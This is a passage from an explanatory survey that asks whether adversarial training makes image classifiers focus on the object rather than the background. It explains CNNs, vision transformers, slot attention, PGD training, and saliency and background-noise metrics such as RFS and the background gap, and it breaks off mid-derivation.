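# Object-centric activations in vision models and whether adversarial training promotes them

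## What counts as object-centric in a vision network, and what adversarial training does

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label it has learned, such as "bird" or "truck". In one common sense, its internal activity is object-centric when it concentrates on the part of the image the object occupies and not on the surroundings. Researchers developed adversarial training for security, to make such networks withstand small changes to an image that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. The training also changes a good deal inside the network, and researchers disagree about whether it strengthens the focus on the object.

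### One photograph, two kinds of network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) might take as input a photograph of a bird on a branch, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values for each pixel. It slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the photograph. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero. The result is the activation of that filter's unit at that position. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes this process in AlexNet, one of the first modern CNNs. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, at every fourth pixel. One filter might give high values along the slanting edge of the branch and zero over plain sky. A unit's activations over the whole image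 form its feature map, so the first layer turns the photograph into 96 feature maps.

Pooling layers then shrink the maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and later layers apply new filters to the resulting maps. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, and each activation there depends on a large area of the photograph. The maps are coarse by this point but keep the image's layout, so activations near the top left come mostly from the top left of the image. Three further layers discard this layout, and the last has one unit for each of 1,000 categories.

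A vision transformer works on patches instead. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for the bird photograph, and turned each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They also added a class token, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, attention heads mix the 197 tokens. For each token, a head computes 197 weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of information from all the tokens. One head's weights therefore form a 197 by 197 matrix, the kind that *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) studies. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 of these matrices for a single photograph.

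After the last layer, the network computes the label from the class token alone, so people usually look at the class token's row in the table. Its patch weights, laid over the photograph, form an attention map. If most of the weight falls on the bird, the map shows a bird-shaped blob. But the map may not show where in the photograph the information came from. A CNN filter in an early layer covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas a transformer head can connect the beak to the far corner of the sky in the first layer. A token that began as a patch of sky may therefore carry information about the bird by the time the class token draws on it.

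For either network, the gradient of the "bird" score with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers use gradients to draw saliency maps, which estimate each pixel's influence on the output. Attackers use gradients to find the changes that do the most damage, and adversarial training depends on finding these changes.

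A network's middle layers can respond strongly to the bird even when that response has little effect on the label. Reliance, which is how much the output changes when someone alters a region or feature, therefore differs from how brightly that region appears in a map.

### Slots, units and regions

"Object-centric" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers seldom say which one they intend.

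In the strictest sense, an object-centric representation has a separate compartment for each object. The best-known version comes from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). Its module sorts the feature vectors that a CNN has computed across the image into a fixed number of slots, each of which is a vector that starts out random. In every round, the module scores how well each feature vector matches each slot, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one *across the slots*, so the slots compete for each piece of the image. If a feature vector from the bird's wing scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others, the first slot gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get about 0.11 each. Each slot is then updated using an average of the feature vectors, weighted by how strongly each was assigned to it. Three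 rounds were enough in their experiments. They trained the module without labels by having a decoder rebuild the image from the slots, decoding each slot separately to produce its own region.

On CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with a few simple solids, the slots recovered the true grouping of pixels almost perfectly, scoring 98.8 on an index that excludes the background and gives 100 for a perfect match. For real photographs, *FORLA* (2025) reports that recent slot models reconstruct the feature maps of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels.

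A slot-based model can be object-centric without being robust to image corruption. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested six object-centric models on images degraded by blur, clouds, noise and similar corruptions, and scored them by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. SPAIR, one of the better models, fell from 73% on clean scenes to 49% on scenes with clouds. These were natural corruptions, not attacks, so the result is not direct evidence about adversarial training.

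A looser meaning concerns single units that respond to a kind of object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a CNN that had learned to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. For each unit they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 1%, and compared those positions with the outlines of 1,825 concepts. Nobody had given the network a label for airplanes, yet unit 150 turned out to respond to them. Its IoU with airplane outlines was only 9%. Still, a simple threshold on that one unit told ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. (ImageNet is the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.)

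Bau and colleagues also switched off the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which cut the network's accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Those units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which most people would call background in a photograph of a skier. So a network can have many "object" units and still rely little on the object a person would name.

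Gale and colleagues doubt that object detectors of this kind exist. They counted hits and false alarms for the most selective units they could find in AlexNet and two later networks, and found that the units missed many members of their supposed class, fired for many non-members, or both. Much of the disagreement depends on how strictly one defines "detector". The usual test, Network Dissection, labels a unit if its IoU reaches 4%. Unit 150 easily exceeds that threshold, even though most of the combined area of its activations and the labelled object lies outside their overlap.

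In the remaining, regional sense, activity is object-centric if it concentrates inside the object mask, an outline of the object (here, the bird) drawn by hand or with a segmentation model. The pixels inside the mask are the foreground, and those outside it are the background. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025) uses the word in roughly this way, but for what a network relies on rather than where it activates. In that paper, networks trained on the central part of the visual field depended more on the foreground object and less on its surroundings. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) applies "object-centric" to attention heads that separate foreground from background but cannot tell one object from another. If there were two birds on the branch, those heads would give a single blob, where a slot model ought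 to give two slots. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) is even further from the regional sense. It tests whether patches of the same object have similar representations, which falls between the slot and regional senses.

The dispute over adversarial training is mainly about regions, because an ordinary classifier has no slots and adversarial training does not add any. Units also matter, since a change in what they respond to can shift where the activity falls. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran Network Dissection on three CNNs before and after adversarial training, and found fewer units for objects and parts afterwards and more for colours and textures. Within the "object" category, the adversarially trained AlexNet had 11 fewer units for people and 40 more for sky.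 A sky unit will be active around the bird, not on it. These counts seem to weigh against the idea that adversarial training concentrates activity on objects, but they don't measure how much the output depends on each unit.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average error on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average:

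$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change made to the image, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum represents the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. A network trained this way is a robust model, and one trained on unaltered images is a standard model.

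Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Add a little random noise to the photograph, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the nearest permitted image. This is the projection.
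5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then train the network on the result, still with the label "bird".

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change that people barely notice. Their robust model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. With ordinary training the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

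To test whether PGD comes close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that gradient-based attacks could not raise the loss much further. The number of steps matters. When they trained a network on attacks that took a single large step, it adapted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

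The budget means little until one says how to measure the size of a change, and that is the job of the norm, the p in the formula. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Consider an image of only four values, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, use in their survey of the field:

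| Change to the four values | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The ℓ2 norm treats the two changes as equal, while under ℓ∞ the second is twice as large. At full size the difference is dramatic. The bird photograph has 150,528 values. Chen and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and an attacker who spreads that evenly can move each value by less than 0.008, about 2 levels out of 255. An attacker who concentrates it can push nine values all the way from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget rules out that kind of concentration and instead lets the attacker use the full allowance everywhere at once, on the bird and the sky alike. (For ℓ2 attacks, step 3 follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and not just its signs.)

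### Why anyone expects an effect on the object, and what hangs on it

The formula contains no mask to separate feathers from sky, so any focus on the object would have to be a side effect. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect one. Small perturbations do not change what people see in a picture. A network that must ignore the same perturbations can no longer use many faint patterns that people do not use, which pushes it towards features that people do use. This is a good argument for features that people can recognise, but a weaker one for focus on the object, because a broad expanse of blue also remains visible after a change of 8 levels in 255, and blue sky is a decent clue that a small dark shape is a bird.

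Researchers disagree about the effect of adversarial training. Some hold that it shifts the network's activity towards the object and makes the network rely more on the object. Others hold that it makes the network rely more on the background. A third group holds that it changes the kind of feature the network uses, mainly from texture to shape, and either denies that the location of those features changes or leaves that question open.

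*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) was an early report of the shift from texture to shape, and *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) re-examined it under both norms and in transformers. A recent observation in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) suggests a move towards the background in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After adversarial fine-tuning, attention in CLIP's first layer concentrates on bright spots and blank areas of background. But the pattern is nearly identical across images (a similarity of about 0.98), so the heads that produce it may contribute very little to telling birds from trucks. Attention to a region also doesn't show that the model relies on it.

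Whether a network relies on the object matters for interpretability, which means understanding why a network gives the output it does. If it labels a photograph "bird" because of the bird, a person can check that reason against the picture. A network that relies on the branch instead may well miss a bird standing on a pavement and detect birds on empty branches. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs won't reveal the problem, since most of those birds are on branches too. Adversarial training would be a useful remedy if it moved reliance onto the object, but harmful if it only produced tidier maps, because people would then trust the network more without better reason. Either way, it reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, fell from 76.1% to 57.9% on unaltered ImageNet photographs.

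## How focus on the object is measured

A researcher can check whether a network focuses on the bird by mapping how much each part of the photograph affects the network's output, then measuring how much of the map falls inside the object mask. This takes little compute and doesn't alter the photograph, but the map is only an estimate. A more direct test is to corrupt the bird in one copy of the photograph and the branch in another, and check which copy the network misclassifies. However, these altered photographs are unlike anything in the network's training data. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same network, which accounts for part of the dispute over adversarial training.

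### How the maps work

The simplest map is the absolute value of the gradient of the "bird" score. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) compared it with five other methods in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*.

Plain gradients miss pixels whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness until it reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the pixel is dark in the map, even though turning it black would lower the score by 0.5.

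Integrated gradients fix this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real photograph:

$$I_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the score, x the photograph, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from the baseline to the photograph. For the pixel above, the gradient is 1 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 0.625. Multiplying by the brightness of 0.8 gives 0.5, exactly what the pixel contributed. Santos and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the baseline and the number of steps in the sum. The baseline can matter a great deal for object focus. If it is black, x and x′ are equal at every black pixel, so those pixels get zero attribution, and a crow would get almost none even if the network relied on it heavily.

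Grad-CAM starts from feature maps inside the network. In a ResNet-50 the last convolutional layer usually has 2,048 of them, each 7 by 7. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the gradient of the "bird" score with respect to that map's activations, averaged over the 49 positions. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph:

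$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

If one unit has an activation of 4 on the bird and a weight of 0.5, the bird's cell gets 2. If another unit has an activation of 3 on the branch and a weight of −0.2, the branch's cell gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the edge of a highlighted region shows only roughly where the object ends.

For a transformer, people often use the attention map instead, from one head or averaged over several. Its weights don't depend on the label, so the map is the same for "bird" and "branch", while Grad-CAM can produce a different map for each.

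### Turning a map into a number

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, scored Grad-CAM maps in several ways, including intersection over union (IoU). To compute IoU, they scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels at 0.5 or above, and compared that region with the object mask. The formula in their appendix divides by the sum of the two areas without subtracting the overlap, which may be a slip, because taken literally it would give a perfect match a score of only 0.5. IoU ignores everything below the threshold. If a map has one intense spot on a bird's beak, the rest of the bird may fall below half the maximum, and the score will be low even though the whole map lies on the bird.

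Another score is the share of the map's total attribution that lies on the object, which Moayeri and colleagues call saliency precision. Santos and colleagues instead divide the mean attribution on the object by the mean attribution off it, and report this signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The two scores can lead to quite different judgments of the same map.

Suppose the object covers 20% of the pixels, with a mean attribution of 0.03 on it and 0.01 off it. The ratio is 3, which sounds like strong focus. But out of every 100 pixels, the 20 on the object hold 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 and the other 80 hold 80 × 0.01 = 0.8. Only 0.6 out of 1.4, or 43%, lies on the object. If the object filled half the image and the means stayed the same, the share would rise to 75%:

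| Object's part of the image | Ratio of means | Share of attribution on the object | Share for a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 50% |

Both numbers are correct, but the ratio corrects for the size of the object, while the share shows how much of the map is still elsewhere. The value in decibels depends on the convention used. A ratio of 3 is 4.8 decibels under the convention for power and 9.5 under the convention for amplitude. In both conventions, zero decibels means equal brightness on and off the object. Some methods, including integrated gradients, also produce negative values, and the share means little until one decides how to handle them.

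Moayeri and colleagues also computed a recall score. They kept the brightest pixels that together held 75% of a map's total brightness, and measured what fraction of the object those pixels covered. This favours small objects, and a map smeared over the whole picture can score well. Their average precision score uses each pixel's brightness to predict whether the pixel belongs to the object, and summarises how good those predictions are across all thresholds. To find individual failures, they preferred the difference between mean brightness on and off the object. (Their appendix prints this as a quotient, but they report values near zero, which fit a difference better.) Sorting photographs by this difference revealed ships where the map highlighted the water, and birds where it highlighted twigs and feeders.

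A robust model's score on any of these measures is meaningful only when compared with a standard model's score on the same photographs. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that objects in ImageNet are mostly near the centre and fill about half the image on average, as measured by annotators' bounding boxes. A map that highlighted the middle of every photograph, whatever was in it, would therefore score fairly well. For their comparison, Santos and colleagues hand-drew masks for 1,200 images from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with equal numbers from each class and from each of three levels of the model's confidence.

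### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Moayeri and colleagues built a dataset called RIVAL10 to measure how much a model relies on the object, not just how bright the object is in a map. It has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, each of which combines two ImageNet classes. "Bird", for example, consists of goldfinches and house finches. Every photograph comes with an object mask and separate masks for whichever of 18 attributes it shows, such as beaks, wheels and horns. Paid crowd workers drew the masks after passing a test. When the researchers checked the workers' outlines against masks they already had, the average IoU was 0.745. Even people disagreed on about a quarter of the combined area, so an IoU of 1 isn't a realistic target for a network.

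With the masks in hand, they made two spoiled copies of each photograph:

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - m))$$

The mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, n is random noise drawn separately for each pixel value, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the noise position by position. "Clip" keeps the results between 0 and 1. The noise had seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 255-level scale. Each photograph was tested with ten random draws at each strength, for a total of about 350,000 trials for each type of model.

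If background noise barely hurts and object noise hurts badly, the network seems to rely on the object. The raw gap between the two accuracies is misleading, though, because a network that shrugs off noise everywhere will have a small gap whatever it relies on. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their mean. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that mean. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the largest gap is 0.20 when the mean is 0.90 (1.00 and 0.80) and 0.60 when the mean is 0.70 (1.00 and 0.40).

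| a_bg | a_fg | Gap | Mean | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The network in the lower row has half the raw gap of the other network but a higher RFS, because its gap is half of the largest possible for it, compared with a third for the other. RFS ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues also define a version for single photographs, which uses the network's probability for the correct label instead of accuracy.

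When accuracy is near perfect, the denominator of the RFS is tiny, so small differences look large. If two networks both average 0.98, but one has a gap of 0.02 between its two accuracies and the other a gap of 0.01, their RFS values are 0.50 and 0.25. One percentage point of accuracy on the RIVAL10 test set is only about 53 photographs. The same happens when noise pushes both accuracies close to zero. It is safer to look at the two accuracies alongside the RFS.

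Noise of equal strength per pixel also changes a larger region more in total. If the object covers 20% of the image, the background has four times as many pixels, so its noise has about twice the ℓ2 norm. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal ℓ2 noise in both regions and found nearly the same trends, so the difference in size doesn't seem to be a serious problem.

The test reasonably assumes that noise on a region can't matter if the network ignores that region, but noise adds a grainy texture as well as hiding what was there. The grain might lead a network that relies heavily on texture to predict another label. The network would then lose accuracy from background noise even if it had never used the sky or the branch to recognise birds.

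To compare very different models on the same ten classes, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and trained a new final layer on RIVAL10. All the models they compared then reached more than 90% accuracy on clean photographs. RFS therefore describes a network's features as the new layer uses them, on a task much easier than telling 1,000 categories apart.

### Masks that come from a network

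Drawing masks by hand for all of ImageNet would be very expensive. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, got round this by letting a network propose the regions and asking people only to judge them. They used a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3, because units in robust models tend to respond to things that people can name. The procedure goes like this:

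1. For each class, take the photographs that the network assigns to it and average the activation of each unit in the last layer before the scores. Multiply by the weight that connects the unit to the class, and keep the five units with the highest products.
2. Show crowd workers the five photographs that activate a unit most, with heatmaps, and with altered copies that exaggerate whatever the unit responds to. Five workers vote on whether it marks the main object, a separate object or the background.
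3. If the majority says "main object", the unit is a core feature for that class. Otherwise it is spurious.
4. Take the 65 photographs of the class that activate the unit most, and use the unit's activation map on each one as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1.

The resulting set contains 52,521 photographs in 232 classes. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit to be spurious. To check that the maps for each spurious unit highlighted the same thing, workers compared the strongest and weakest examples among its 65 photographs. In 95% of cases, the majority agreed that they did.

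Singla and Feizi then added noise to one kind of region at a time. They call the accuracy with noise on the spurious regions "core accuracy", because only the core regions are left intact, and the accuracy with noise on the core regions "spurious accuracy". Their most striking example is the drake, a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the head, cut it by at most 4.6 points.

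Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and more than a million masks. They also found that the earlier core and spurious accuracies weren't really comparable because they came from different sets of photographs, and that core masks sometimes overlapped spurious ones. To fix this, they use only photographs with a core mask, expand that mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, and count everything outside it as spurious. They combine the two accuracies into relative core sensitivity (RCS), which has the same formula as RFS with core accuracy in place of a_bg and spurious accuracy in place of a_fg. Unlike RFS, RCS needs no new final layer because the network keeps its original task of choosing among 1,000 classes.

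Whether a unit is "core" depends on the class, so the term does not mean quite the same as "foreground". One unit that responds to mountains is spurious for the Alpine ibex and core for the volcano. A core mask may also cover only the duck's head, which is why the expansion was necessary.

Using these masks to judge robust models may be somewhat circular, since the masks come from a robust model and mark where its units respond most. Noise in those places might disrupt other robust models especially strongly, which would make them look more focused on core features than they are. If this bias exists, a high RCS for a robust model is weaker evidence of that focus than it seems, and a low RCS is somewhat stronger evidence against it.

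### Removing or swapping the background

The crudest test is to remove the whole background. Moayeri and colleagues set every background pixel to mid-grey and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks have not trained on photographs with large blank areas, so a drop in accuracy could come from the missing background or from the unfamiliar look of the picture. Singla and Feizi decided against blacking out regions for the same reason. To help separate the two causes, Moayeri and colleagues also trained a new final layer on the greyed photographs. If accuracy recovers, the features still carried enough information about the object. Another precaution is to use several fills. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white, and on random noise whose fine detail is weaker than its coarse detail, much as in natural photographs. If accuracy drops with only one fill, the drop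 probably has more to do with that fill than with the object.

Swapping in another natural background avoids blank areas. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. They made seven altered versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
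|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle of repeated background in its place | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photograph of the next class in the list |

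(No-FG is not purely background, because the silhouette still gives away the object's shape.)

Their main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would also count the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. It lost about 14 points when the background came from another photograph of the same class, and the background gap is the further 6 points it lost when the background no longer fit the label.

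The training data can affect the gap as much as any property of the network. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same architecture on photographs from the nine classes alone instead of ImageNet, the gap grew from 6.0 to 14.3 points, and they could not explain why. A fair test of adversarial training therefore has to hold the training images constant. Robust models are also less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy has less room to fall. Dividing the gap by the accuracy on Mixed-Same helps correct for this. For the ImageNet-trained network, this relative gap is 6.0 / 82.3, or 7.3%.

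They also counted the background of a photograph as necessary if the network classified the original correctly but got the Mixed-Rand version wrong. This applied to about 35% of photographs for networks trained on the unaltered images. Some of those failures probably come from the pasting rather than the change of background.

The cut-outs are imperfect. Xiao and colleagues located objects with ImageNet's bounding boxes and GrabCut, an automatic segmentation algorithm, rather than hand-drawn masks, so some of the old background may remain around an object's edge. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a stricter way to use the same images. It pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object at the same position and size, so only the background differs within a pair.

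An average gap can also hide the effect of object size. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects at several sizes onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. When the object was centred and covered a quarter of the image, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 65.9% on the object's own background and 46.6% on a random one. When the object covered only a sixteenth of the image, the accuracies were 38.6% and 8.7%. The network therefore lost 29% of its accuracy on the larger objects and 77% on the smaller ones when the background was random.

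Waterbirds is a smaller and more artificial test, in which a model must tell landbirds from waterbirds in images of cut-out birds on scenes of land or water. The scene matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The measure is the difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) applied it to robust models by training only a new final layer on Waterbirds. Because the scene usually matches the bird in the training images, training encourages the new layer to use the scene. A large gap therefore shows that the network's features make the scene easy to use, but not necessarily that the network relied on scenes in its original task.

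The same paper has a measure for linear models, where the researcher decides in advance which features are core and which are spurious. It is the fraction of the squared weights θ that falls on the set S of spurious features:

$$\mathrm{NFS}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S}\theta_i^2}{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

With weights of 2 and 1 on two core features and 1 on a spurious feature, the fraction is 1/6, or 0.17. The fraction depends on the units of each feature. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten changes the fraction but not the output.

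### Single units and slots

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues used to find their airplane unit, scores a unit over a whole collection of images. Every pixel in the collection has labels for the concepts present there, such as "sky", "wheel" or "red". The cut-off for the unit's top 1% of activations is set across all positions in all images, so a unit may pass it many times in one photograph and never in another. The method enlarges the feature maps to the size of the labels and adds up the unit's overlap with each concept over all the images. It then divides this sum by the total area that either the unit or the concept covers, which gives the IoU. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it reaches 4%.

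The fixed 1% explains why the scores look so low. If a concept covers 5% of all the pixels in the collection, a unit that fires on 1% of them can reach an IoU of at most 1/5, or 20%, even if every pixel it fires on belongs to the concept. A low score can therefore mean that the unit is inaccurate, or just that the concept covers many pixels.

In the RIVAL10 paper, Moayeri and colleagues ran a related test on parts of objects. For each unit in the last layer of a robust ResNet-50, they took the ten training photographs of a class that activated it most, made a Grad-CAM map for the unit, and computed the map's IoU with the mask of an attribute such as a dog's floppy ears. They then picked the best unit for each attribute. Because one of some 2,000 units may match well by chance, they checked the selected units on photographs not used in the selection. The IoU was still above 0.5 on average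 in the cases they considered.

Slot models need a different score, because their slots come in no particular order. The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of pixels. The plain Rand index, R, is the fraction of pairs on which the model and the true masks agree, either because both put the two pixels in the same group or because both separate them. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance, E[R]:

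$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The 98.8 that Locatello and colleagues reported for CLEVR6 is this index times 100, computed on foreground pixels only. Because the background is left out, a slot that held the bird and half the sky would not lower the score by including the sky.

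## The case that adversarial training draws a network to the object

The earliest evidence for this position came from plots of loss gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a reduced ImageNet with broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. They plotted the gradient of each network's loss with respect to the input pixels, with no processing except scaling and clipping the values for display. The standard networks' gradients looked much like coloured static, while the robust networks' gradients showed the edges of whatever was in the photograph.

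They also attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training (an ℓ2 budget of 40 instead of 1 on the cut-down ImageNet). Attacks on a standard network produced images that looked like the original photograph with added noise. Attacks on a robust network produced visible features of a different class, sometimes clear enough that a person might mistake the image for a member of that class. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) still noted that claims that robust models see as people do rested mostly on visualisations.

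Their explanation concerns which clues stay reliable under attack. In a hypothetical task with two labels, +1 and −1, each example has ten thousand faint clues and one strong one. Each faint clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 when the label is +1 or −0.04 when it is −1. A single faint clue is nearly useless, but the average of all ten thousand has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time.

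An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.08 can move each faint clue's mean from 0.04 to −0.04. The average of the faint clues then almost always indicates the wrong label, while the strong clue barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting, ordinary training gives a common type of linear classifier over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one. Adversarial training makes the classifier use the strong clue, which gives it 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

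In a photograph, the faint clues would be patterns too weak for people to see, so a network that drops them should have a gradient that shows visible features, as in the pictures. Like the argument of Engstrom and colleagues, though, this doesn't establish that the network relies on the object, because the strong clue may be the blue of the sky rather than the bird.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found such gradients under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became significantly more robust to attack. So these gradients seem to come with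 robustness in general, not just with adversarial training.

### Why a robust classifier's gradient resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, worked out why this should happen in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two labels. The classifier multiplies each pixel value in the image x by its own weight, adds up the products, and picks a label by the sign of the total. This total is written ⟨x, z⟩, where z is the vector of weights. The robustness ρ(x) is the ℓ2 size of the smallest change e to the image that flips the label.

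1. To flip the label, the change has to push the total past zero, so |⟨e, z⟩| must be at least |⟨x, z⟩|.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨e, z⟩| is at most ‖e‖‖z‖, and it reaches that value only if e points along z or directly against it.
3. The change must therefore have a size of at least |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖, and a change of that size along the line of z, in the direction that shrinks the total, just reaches the boundary.

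This gives

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

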